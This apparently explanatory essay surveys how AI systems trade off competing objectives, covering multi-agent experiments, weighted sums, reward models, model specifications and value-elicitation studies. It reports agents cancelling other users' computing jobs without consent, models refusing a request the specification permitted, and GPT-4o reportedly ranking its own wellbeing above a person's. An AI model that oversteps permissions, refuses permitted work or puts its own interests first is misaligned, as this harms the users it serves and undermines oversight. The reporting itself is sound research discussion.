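The researchers compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others. The table gives results for two Anthropic models when the agents could communicate. For computing and software, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient displaced to make room.

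| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the member's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget managed only 7% and 2%. But at the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message each other, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

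Many of these failures had little to do with comparing ends. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always messaged the ordering agent about the request, but the agent often paid before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

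The computing budget did require a ranking, because some jobs had to go unfinished. For scoring, Paliskara and colleagues assigned each job a value based on the importance its user had described, so the coordinator's higher score means it came closer to their ranking. Someone who gave more weight to equal treatment might score the same runs differently. GPT and Qwen agents, for instance, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

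Using separate agents did not remove the trade-off between users. The outcome depended partly on which agents acted first or interfered most, even though nobody had judged that their users' jobs mattered more. The most successful remedies for the computing budget and the software deadline restored a common ranking. For the computing budget, the team had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value, and such teams outscored the coordinator when there were four or eight users. For the software deadline, the researchers told a leader and all the agents the release manager's order of priority, and the leader dropped the last correction in that order. The teams then reached 97% of the best achievable value. This worked because the release manager had the authority to set priorities for everyone, but people whose agents only share a resource may have nobody with that authority.

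## How optimising systems combine objectives

The release manager supplied the single ranking that a team of agents acted on. Software that pursues several objectives by itself also needs guidance on how to combine them, and engineers have two standard methods. In scalarisation, people decide beforehand how to turn the objectives into one score, usually by giving each a weight and adding up the results. In Pareto optimisation, the software discards dominated options and people choose among the rest.

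### Weights in a driving planner

The planning software in a self-driving car must constantly choose among possible paths. Wang (2025) describes the standard design in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. The planner gives each path a penalty score by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then picks the path with the lowest score.

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and only three of these terms differ between its two possible paths.

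| Path | Risk | Discomfort | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If every weight is 1, overtaking has a total penalty of 6 and waiting has a total penalty of 8, so the car overtakes. If only the weight on risk is raised to 3, overtaking has a penalty of 12 and waiting 10, so the car waits. The two paths tie when the weight on risk is 2. The weights are trade-off rates supplied to the planner, as claim (a) implies.

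Engineers set these weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, they look for values that work reliably across driving conditions, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. But an engineer who watches the car squeeze past the cyclist and then raises the weight on risk has judged that the time saved was not worth the danger. Someone also had to decide what the risk column contains. If it contains the sum of the cyclist's and the passengers' risk, the two count equally, whatever weight the total gets.

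Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, observe that a car's engineers are mostly not ethicists or legal experts, and may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. They conclude that other people must set the trade-offs and need a clear explanation of which ones are available.

A weighted sum also limits what a system can choose. Suppose Ruth considers only care and music. The teaching post scores 8 and 2, the touring orchestra 3 and 9, and the concert hall 5 and 5. No job beats another on both, but no weights make the concert hall win. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 5, while the better of the other two jobs scores at least 5.5. Someone who wanted a reasonable amount of both could instead judge each job by its lower score, and the concert hall would then win. That rule also gives each job a single number, so the limitation comes from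 adding weighted scores, not from using one number.

### Undominated policies for donated livers

Officials need a rule for how far a donated liver may travel. Sharing livers over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but it costs more, and the organ may deteriorate on the way. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the website for a 2020 study by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, describes how they compared policies for the United States.

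They simulated each policy using historical records of waiting lists, changes in patients' condition and organ arrivals from 2010 and 2011, and averaged the results of 20 runs. Wang reports that they tested hundreds of versions, which fell into seven types. One type first offers the liver to the most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles, then ranks everyone else by

score = severity of illness − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

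Suppose a policy ranks patients by severity minus λ times their distance in miles. One patient has a severity of 35 and is 400 miles away, while another has a severity of 30 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, the sicker patient ranks first, with a score of 31 against 29.5. If λ is 0.02, the nearer patient ranks first, with a score of 29 against 27. Each policy of this type is a scalarised rule because it combines severity and distance into a single score, with λ as the trade-off rate between them.

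For each policy, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded deaths, transport distances and times, the share of organs sent by air, and how much patients' typical severity at transplant varied between regions. Where this variation is large, patients in some places have to become sicker before they get a liver. They also broke down deaths and transplants by age, gender, race and region. They then plotted the main outcomes against each other as trade-off curves, which showed which policies were undominated. Rather than try to calculate the right λ, they left the choice among these policies to the policy community.

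This method lets people see the consequences before they judge. An official can more easily consider how many deaths to accept for a smaller gap between regions than decide whether λ should be 0.01 or 0.02. But the researchers had already made some judgements when they chose which outcomes to plot. If they had left out regional differences, a policy that reduced them but lengthened journeys might have looked dominated, and officials might never have considered it.

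Officials later used a similar approach for lungs. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) describes how analysts showed a committee the trade-offs between outcomes, and how the committee selected weights that the analysts had highlighted. The resulting policy took effect across the United States on 9 March 2023. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that each patient now receives a composite score for each organ offer, and the patient with the most points has priority. The committee therefore used an analysis of undominated policies to choose the weights for a scalarised rule. The analysts probably influenced that choice, since they decided which weights to highlight.

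### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers have argued about whether one number can represent every goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further in *Reward is Enough* and argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They thought that one reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods designed for several objectives solved special cases.

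Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, because a list of rewards may contain just one. They pointed out that maximising a weighted sum can't select some undominated options. They also argued that a system that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can show which trade-off led to a bad result.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show that, on their interpretation of the hypothesis, a single reward that depends only on the latest step can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, including completeness. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two possible histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. For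 example, suppose the factor is 1 and a taxi is equally likely to make either of two journeys. Its owner must then be indifferent to which journey begins with an extra red light.

Having several objectives does not in itself violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If its owner's preferences over all the possible results meet the conditions, a single reward can represent those preferences.

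Some goals break the conditions. Suppose the taxi must save as much time as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. A fast route saves 10 minutes and uses 12 units, and a slower one saves 4 minutes and uses 8. The owner prefers the slower route because the fast one exceeds the limit. Mixing each route half and half with a third, which saves no time and uses 6 units, reverses this preference. The fast mixture saves 5 minutes and uses 9 units on average, while the slower mixture saves 2 minutes and uses 7. Both meet the limit, so the owner prefers the fast mixture. This reversal violates Independence, and Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

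Incommensurable options violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incommensurability.

Few of the formal points are still disputed, but researchers are still exploring which forms of reward can express which preferences. Bowling and colleagues connected rewards with preferences using assumptions that Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe as one choice among many. Newer systems can keep several rewards separate. *LEMUR* (2026), for example, learns a different reward model from each stream of human feedback. However, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the main methods for handling several rewards still combine them into one number to optimise.

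### The Identification Problem

Wang argues that neither standard method can recognise a hard choice, and calls this the Identification Problem. A weighted sum presupposes complete preferences, because it gives each option a number, so one option ranks higher or the two tie. A tie does not indicate incommensurability, since a slight improvement to one option would break it. When the weight on risk is 2, overtaking the cyclist and waiting both have a total penalty of 9, but if waiting took slightly less time, the car would wait.

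Pareto optimisation avoids this assumption but cannot distinguish three situations:

- One option is clearly better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither dominates the other if eating cake is one of the objectives.
- The options are equally good. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges.
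- The options are incommensurable. Another shopper may have no preference between the same two bundles, and still have none after someone adds a grape to one of them.

In all three cases the software returns both options. Measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities between the options does not help either, since an even spread may also mean that they are equally good or that the system lacks information.

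Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. A scalarised system would need exact weights for efficiency and fairness, even though experts might agree that none are correct. People may also distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard, just as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. Finally, a system that learns from people's choices cannot distinguish a preference for Lisbon over Barcelona from an arbitrary pick. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a related result in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. People forced to choose between incomparable options may reverse their choices when asked again, and a system that assumes complete preferences will then treat them as irrational.

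The second reason is the weakest, since Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without expecting the programs to recognise hard choices. The first and third reasons apply to any system that has to act on people's values, whether or not anyone distrusts it.

A system could also learn from people who are allowed to say they cannot compare two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The model estimates how much the options differ on each objective. A large total advantage makes a preference more likely, while a wide spread between gains and losses makes incomparability more likely.

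For example, suppose there are two objectives and the model's sensitivity to conflict is 0.5. If the first option is 10 points better on one objective and 1 point worse on the other, the most likely answer is that it is better. If it is 5 points better on one and 5 worse on the other, the most likely answer is that the two options are incomparable, and raising the gain to 5.2 does not change this. The model can thus distinguish some lopsided trade-offs from hard ones, which Pareto optimisation cannot do. But the judgement comes from the people who compare the options, and Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti let participants choose between "indifferent" and "don't know", though only for small gambles.

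### An ensemble of weightings

Wang suggests another solution, inspired by Rabinowicz and Hájek's jury of permissible orderings. A system would contain several scalarised models, each with slightly different weights. If all of them ranked the same option highest, the system would prefer it. Otherwise, it would classify the choice as hard.

Suppose a traveller scores Lisbon 8 for affordability and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona 5 for affordability and 8 for architecture. The weights on affordability and architecture add up to 1. The ensemble has three models.

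| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Barcelona | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | Lisbon |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | Barcelona |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | Barcelona |

A majority vote would select Barcelona, but Wang's rule requires unanimity, so the system reports a hard choice. If a cheaper flight raises Lisbon's score for cost to 8.2, its totals in the three models become 6.52, 6.1 and 5.68. Lisbon still scores higher than Barcelona in the first model and lower in the other two. If the cities are incommensurable, a small improvement like this should not settle the choice.

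The ensemble's models can all give the cities equal overall scores only if the cities have the same score for cost and the same score for architecture. The ensemble would therefore wrongly classify the choice as hard for a traveller who was exactly indifferent between a cheap city and a beautiful one.

Disagreement within the ensemble also does not show why the choice is hard. Someone who believed that one weight was correct, but knew only that it lay between 0.4 and 0.6, could do the same calculation and get the same disagreement. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, a method for decisions under uncertainty, partly because the ensemble's designer assumes that no single correct weight exists. The calculation cannot test that assumption. A further question, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem, is what the system should do once it has found a hard choice.

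The result also depends on which weights the designer permits. On the original scores, Lisbon wins whenever the weight on cost is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If the designer allows only weights from 0.6 to 0.7, Lisbon wins by 6.4 to 6.2 at a weight of 0.6 and by 6.8 to 5.9 at 0.7. Lisbon then scores higher in every model, and the choice no longer counts as hard, although nothing about either city has changed. If the designer allows only weights from 0.4 to 0.5, Barcelona scores higher in every model.

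Setting the permitted range is therefore a judgement about the ends. Someone who rules out weights on cost below 0.6 is judging that a point of architecture is worth at most two-thirds of a point of cost. The range also determines which improvements count as small. If it extends down to 0.4, even a perfect 10 for cost would not put Lisbon first in every model, because at 0.4 Lisbon would score 6.4 and Barcelona 6.8.

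If the designer narrows the range to a single weight, the ensemble becomes an ordinary weighted sum and classifies no choice as hard. Allowing every weight from 0 to 1 makes nearly every trade-off count as hard, because the models all rank the same city first only when it is better for both objectives. The scores for Lisbon and Barcelona do not determine how wide the range should be.

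## The trade-offs language models have acquired

The designer of an ensemble can write down the weights it permits, but nobody does this for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on judgements of its answers. Those judgements involve trade-offs, for example between frankness and comfort, so the model can learn to trade one end against another at rates that nobody ever stated as numbers.

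### From a rater's choice to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a second system that gives every answer a score. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

chance that the rater picks answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2.

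If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is 50%. If answer 1 is one point ahead, the chance is 73%. The developers adjust the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

The result is a form of scalarisation in which the raters' choices supply the weights. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that he is tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer tells him to see a doctor at once and mentions a possible brain tumour. Another also tells him to see a doctor but adds that he will soon feel better. A rater who puts accuracy first may pick the first answer, while one who wants to spare him anxiety may pick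 the second. The reward model receives the choice without the reason for it.

### How "neither is better" disappears

Raters usually have to pick one answer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a rater therefore cannot report that she finds two answers incomparable.

Suppose a rater cannot rank the frank answer against the gentle one, so she picks at random. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in the frank answer. She always picks the corrected version over the original, but she still picks at random between the corrected version and the gentle answer. This is the pattern in the small improvement argument, and no set of scores can reproduce it. If she compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put the corrected frank answer first, the gentle answer second and the original frank answer last. They predict that she will pick the gentle answer over the original frank one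 68% of the time, and the corrected frank one over the gentle one just as often, although she picks at random in both cases.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider when a machine that assists someone will let her overrule it. Earlier work showed that a machine has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what she wants and treats her as irrational. Forcing her to choose between incomparable answers can hide her uncertainty. It can also make her look irrational, which can weaken the machine's incentive to defer to her.

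### Raters with different aims

Developers train a reward model on the pooled choices of many raters. Those choices can depend on information missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which objective she is applying. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that in this case, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and there is enough data, the model's scores rank the answers by Borda count, meaning by how often each answer wins its comparisons. This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

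A reward model fitted to the choices of the five voters in the earlier example would therefore score Q highest. It would predict that people pick Q over P about 58% of the time, although three of the five voters prefer P.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students badly. Suppose 80% of users are rich and each gains 1 unit when the chatbot omits the grant, while each of the others gains 20 units when the chatbot mentions it. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 = 4 units per user, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for omitting it. But the reward model is trained on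 comparisons that record only which response each user preferred, and omission wins 80% of them.

If users instead rated each answer by how much it helped them, a model fitted to the ratings by least squares would learn each answer's average rating and favour including the grant. Those averages are meaningful only if one user's unit of helpfulness is comparable with another's, and Harsanyi's theorem does not settle whether it is.

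To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The range showed where the two aims conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Like LEMUR's separate reward models, this method preserves the disagreement, but developers still have to decide what the language model should do about it.

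### Written principles

Developers also write principles for their models. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In an earlier account of the constitution, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, Anthropic said that the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it revises an answer or judges which of two is better. Each principle comes up many times during training, but this procedure doesn't rank the principles. How often caution prevails over helpfulness depends on which principles are on the list, how often each comes up and how the model interprets it.

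Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict. They took 21 principles from a public consultation and applied them to pairs of answers that human raters had already judged. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answer complied better, or that neither did. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In those cases the rater had to use discretion, as a judge does when legal principles conflict.

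In a dataset from Anthropic that focused on avoiding harm, the raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle took priority in every conflict. The raters also went against the principles in 28.9% of cases where the principles did not conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) attributes this to raters misreading or ignoring the principles, which means that the principles developers write down can differ from those they enforce. Alternatively, the raters may have cared about something not on the list, or GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle required.

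Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the trained models had acquired the raters' priorities. The table shows the percentage of pairs of principles that each system ranked in the opposite order from the raters in Anthropic's dataset.

| Base model | Reward model | Language model before training | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14 | 69 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 39 | 44 |

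The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. But training the language models on those rewards brought them no measurably closer to the raters, since the small increases are within the margin of error. These were small models, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reversed more than a third of the pairs. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model makes the same trade-offs as the people who rated its answers.

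### Conflicts within a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that written principles fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats, assuring his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs.

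Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored how far each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers differed substantially across most of the models. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini to emphasise emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI to favour efficiency.

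Zhang and colleagues also compared answers from five OpenAI models with the 2025 Model Spec, then the only detailed specification open to the public. By majority vote, three AI judges found that all five models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the Spec, which limited dangerous content but also required models to assume the best about users' intentions. If a request could serve either legitimate research or someone who meant harm, a model would break one of these rules whether it answered or refused.

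Other rules gave users a choice that the models did not allow. The Spec let users ask for an argument from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. But all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good.

The Spec also left some matters open. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found all the answers compliant. But any two judges agreed on only about 70% of answers, often because they interpreted the rules differently, so the exact violation rates are uncertain.

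### Implied exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' trade-offs directly. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these events and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders. Then they fitted a utility function with some random variation to the answers, much as developers fit a reward model to human choices.

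The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems had emerged.

They also asked about quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve for each good:

utility of N units = a × ln N + b.

Suppose a is 1 for lives in both the United States and Japan, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues inferred roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, and reported that the model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

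### Allowing the model not to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. When it had four possible answers, each favouring one country or the other, it ranked some countries above others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that in every comparison.

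They conclude that such rankings are largely a product of the question. This is a serious objection to treating the exchange rates as GPT-4o's settled values, but it doesn't make them irrelevant. "No preference" may itself be a learned response to questions about the worth of lives. And a system with one home-care visit left to allot cannot answer "No preference", so its forced choices may be the better guide to what it would do.

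Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model gave one of these answers in at least 48% of the comparisons, and some gave them every time. They then ranked the values by the remaining definite answers and compared this ranking with the models' forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose between the abstract values and about 0.7 when it could decline. When the models could decline in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices were left. This suggests that models have some firm priorities but lack them in many comparisons.

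"Equal Preference" seems to mean indifference, but "Depends" could reflect either incommensurability or a need for more facts. Mahajan and colleagues counted both answers as neutral. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpreted this as indifference and recorded the options as tied, but a model that could not rank the options might have answered the same way.

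### Improving one option

A better test is to improve one option and see whether the choice changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a similar test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the events that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same event.

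On average, models passed this test for only 59.5% of the combinations. The table shows the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

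The models could recognise the improvements, choosing the better of two versions of the same event about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and most curves did rise overall. Even so, the largest GPT-5.4 did worse than the medium one, which counts against the claim that coherence increases with model size.

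Ajayi and colleagues treat the dips as incoherence. But a model that could not rank the event against its rival would still have to pick one, and its arbitrary picks might change with the wording of each version. The model would look decisive if it made the same pick every time it saw the same wording. Forced choice therefore makes it hard to tell incomplete preferences from inconsistent ones, as it does with human raters.

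A test for incommensurability would combine the two methods by offering neutral answers and then improving one option slightly. If a model answered "Equal Preference" both before and after the improvement, it could not be treating the options as equal, but it might still be uncertain which was better. Wang is therefore right that the test would not be conclusive, but goes further in arguing that no study of choices alone can identify incommensurability, because recognising it takes reflection on the concept.

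### Whether the model is choosing

Wang has a more basic objection to all these measurements. He argues that when he asks a language model to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, it predicts what text should come next and so plays the role of someone making a decision. In his view, it isn't weighing affordability against architecture, and it has no aim of its own to save money or enjoy the weather. He thinks the same is true of agents, which are language models that can act directly, because they work in the same way underneath.

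Some of the evidence supports him. One model can produce very different rankings for different roles. When Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model answer as various American politicians, its rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Models also don't reliably act on a ranking that someone gives them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas often matched the ranking less well than before.

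Wang's objection is about whether the model is a decision-maker, but a trade-off can take effect without one. Suppose Ruth lets an agent manage her calendar and email, and it accepts a rehearsal on an evening when she usually visits her father. She loses the visit in exchange for the rehearsal, whether or not the agent was playing a role. Paliskara and colleagues' agents paid for group orders before reading a member's request, and some cancelled other users' computing jobs. Wang's own main examples, the planner in a self-driving car and the rule for allocating livers, have no desires either. He can reply that their designers specified the options and objectives, whereas a language model has no such specification. That makes the language model's trade-offs harder to find and correct, but they still affect people.

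### Whose ranking it is

Several groups of people shape a language model's trade-offs, but none of them chooses the final result. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic largely let the raters for one early dataset use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected raters partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. Pooling the raters' choices can produce a ranking that most of them would reject, as in the example of P and Q, and further training can also move the model away from the raters' choices.

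The trade-offs also depend on which model someone uses. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models with downloadable weights for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model soon settled on the same favourites when they repeated the question, but the models agreed little with each other, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. Mazeika and colleagues, however, had found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models got larger. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns everyday purchases and the second mostly large events and policies. On everyday matters, a company that replaces one model with another may change its customers' trade-offs without intending to.

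Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model a ranking that better represented the public. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using census data to create profiles of Americans, and trained a small model to match the share of these simulated citizens who preferred each option. The training reduced the model's political bias. But a language model generated all the citizens' choices, so the ranking was based on one model's prediction of what the public would want.

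Language models trade some people's ends off against others', but not by one complete and consistent ranking. Their priorities are firm in some comparisons, but in others they depend on the role, the format of the question or the exact wording. The developer has the best claim to be the author of these trade-offs, because it selects the raters, writes the principles and decides how to combine them, even though it may not know what trade-offs result. They don't belong to the users, who mostly never see them, or to the raters, whose priorities may not survive training.

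## Whether people, chance or the machine should settle hard choices

Suppose the system that allots home-care visits has one left on Friday afternoon. A man needs help washing, and a woman has spoken to nobody all week. The system has already discarded every dominated schedule, and nothing in the families' priorities ranks the two that remain. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that such a system can only apply a weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a person.

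He thinks that all three fail. A weighting brings back the common measure that the values were supposed to lack. If the system chooses arbitrarily, it can no longer be said to act on human values. Asking a person each time does not scale, and someone's choosing an option does not show that she ought to have chosen it.

Two of these objections are much weaker if the options are incommensurable, as Spizzirri, following Berlin, believes they often are. If neither visit is better, a person who picks one cannot have missed the better one, and tossing a coin does not go against what the families value. The objection to weightings is stronger, but it applies mainly to people who claim that their weights are correct. A council might rank washing above company for a year simply so that similar cases get similar treatment. The system would then apply that ranking, and the council would not need to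 claim that it had discovered what company is worth. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that no longer respond to the people they govern, so he would at least want the council to keep revising its ranking.

### Asking a person

Chang (2024), in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that machines will make more choices for people, as banks' algorithms already do with mortgages. She wants designers to build machines that detect when options are on a par. Wang quotes her as saying that in such cases "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". People already supervise machines in other ways, such as by allowing only a soldier to launch an autonomous weapon. On Chang's proposal, the machine would hand over a choice because the reasons don't settle it, even if the machine has made no mistake.

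An assistant can do a lot before it asks a person to decide. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) describes a system that finds relevant information and helps a person reflect on her values. Ruth might use it to learn how often the orchestra tours in winter, and realise she minds missing her father's birthday more than she had thought. The choice is hard if she still cannot rank the two jobs after this.

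Chang would then have Ruth commit herself to one of them. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that machines can predict how people would commit themselves. But she argued that if a person never actually does so, the machine's values and the person's will differ. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she draws a comparison with well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. These choices need not be bad, but a child who always goes along with them becomes the person her parents wanted.

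Chang's case for halting depends partly on her theory of parity. She allows a machine to toss a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague concept leaves the matter indeterminate. Parity is the only case in which she holds that the relation between the options never permits a toss. So if Raz is right that Ruth's jobs are incomparable, or Broome is right that "better" is vague, Chang's rule would let a machine toss a coin to decide Ruth's career. That seems wrong, which suggests that the best reason for asking Ruth is simply that she has the standing to decide how to live her own life, whichever theory of hard choices is correct.

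Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, concludes that we should decide what to delegate by the structure of the choice. When there is a right answer we are like detectives, but in a hard choice we are more like authors. He rejects keeping only high-stakes decisions for people, because we already let software trade stocks and drive cars. He also rejects keeping only personal decisions, because if there were a correct answer to which job suited someone best, it would be absurd for her to ignore it just because it was about her.

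Whether a machine should ask its user to choose depends on the stakes as well as on whether the options are incommensurable, because the stakes affect whether the choice is worth the user's attention. For example, a traveller may find Lisbon and Barcelona incommensurable and still prefer that her assistant book one rather than interrupt her dinner.

### Goodman's limit

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a stricter conclusion from Chang's theory. Machine learning scores every result with a single number, which cannot represent parity, so Goodman argues that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people should not ask it to.

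His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the algorithm can recommend 90 people. If it recommends every qualified applicant, qualified men and women have the same chance, but it recommends 60% of the men and only 30% of the women. If it recommends the best 45 of each, the overall rates are equal, but it passes over 15 qualified men and recommends 15 unqualified women.

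Goodman holds that rival definitions of fairness like these are on a par, so people must commit themselves to one. The conflict between the definitions does not prove that they are on a par, since one might be better for a particular job. Even if he is right, AI can have a large part in hard choices. He accepts that an algorithm can apply a definition once people have committed themselves to it. The algorithm may then make thousands of recommendations based on their ranking of the two kinds of fairness, without ranking them itself.

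### Speed, volume and what happens meanwhile

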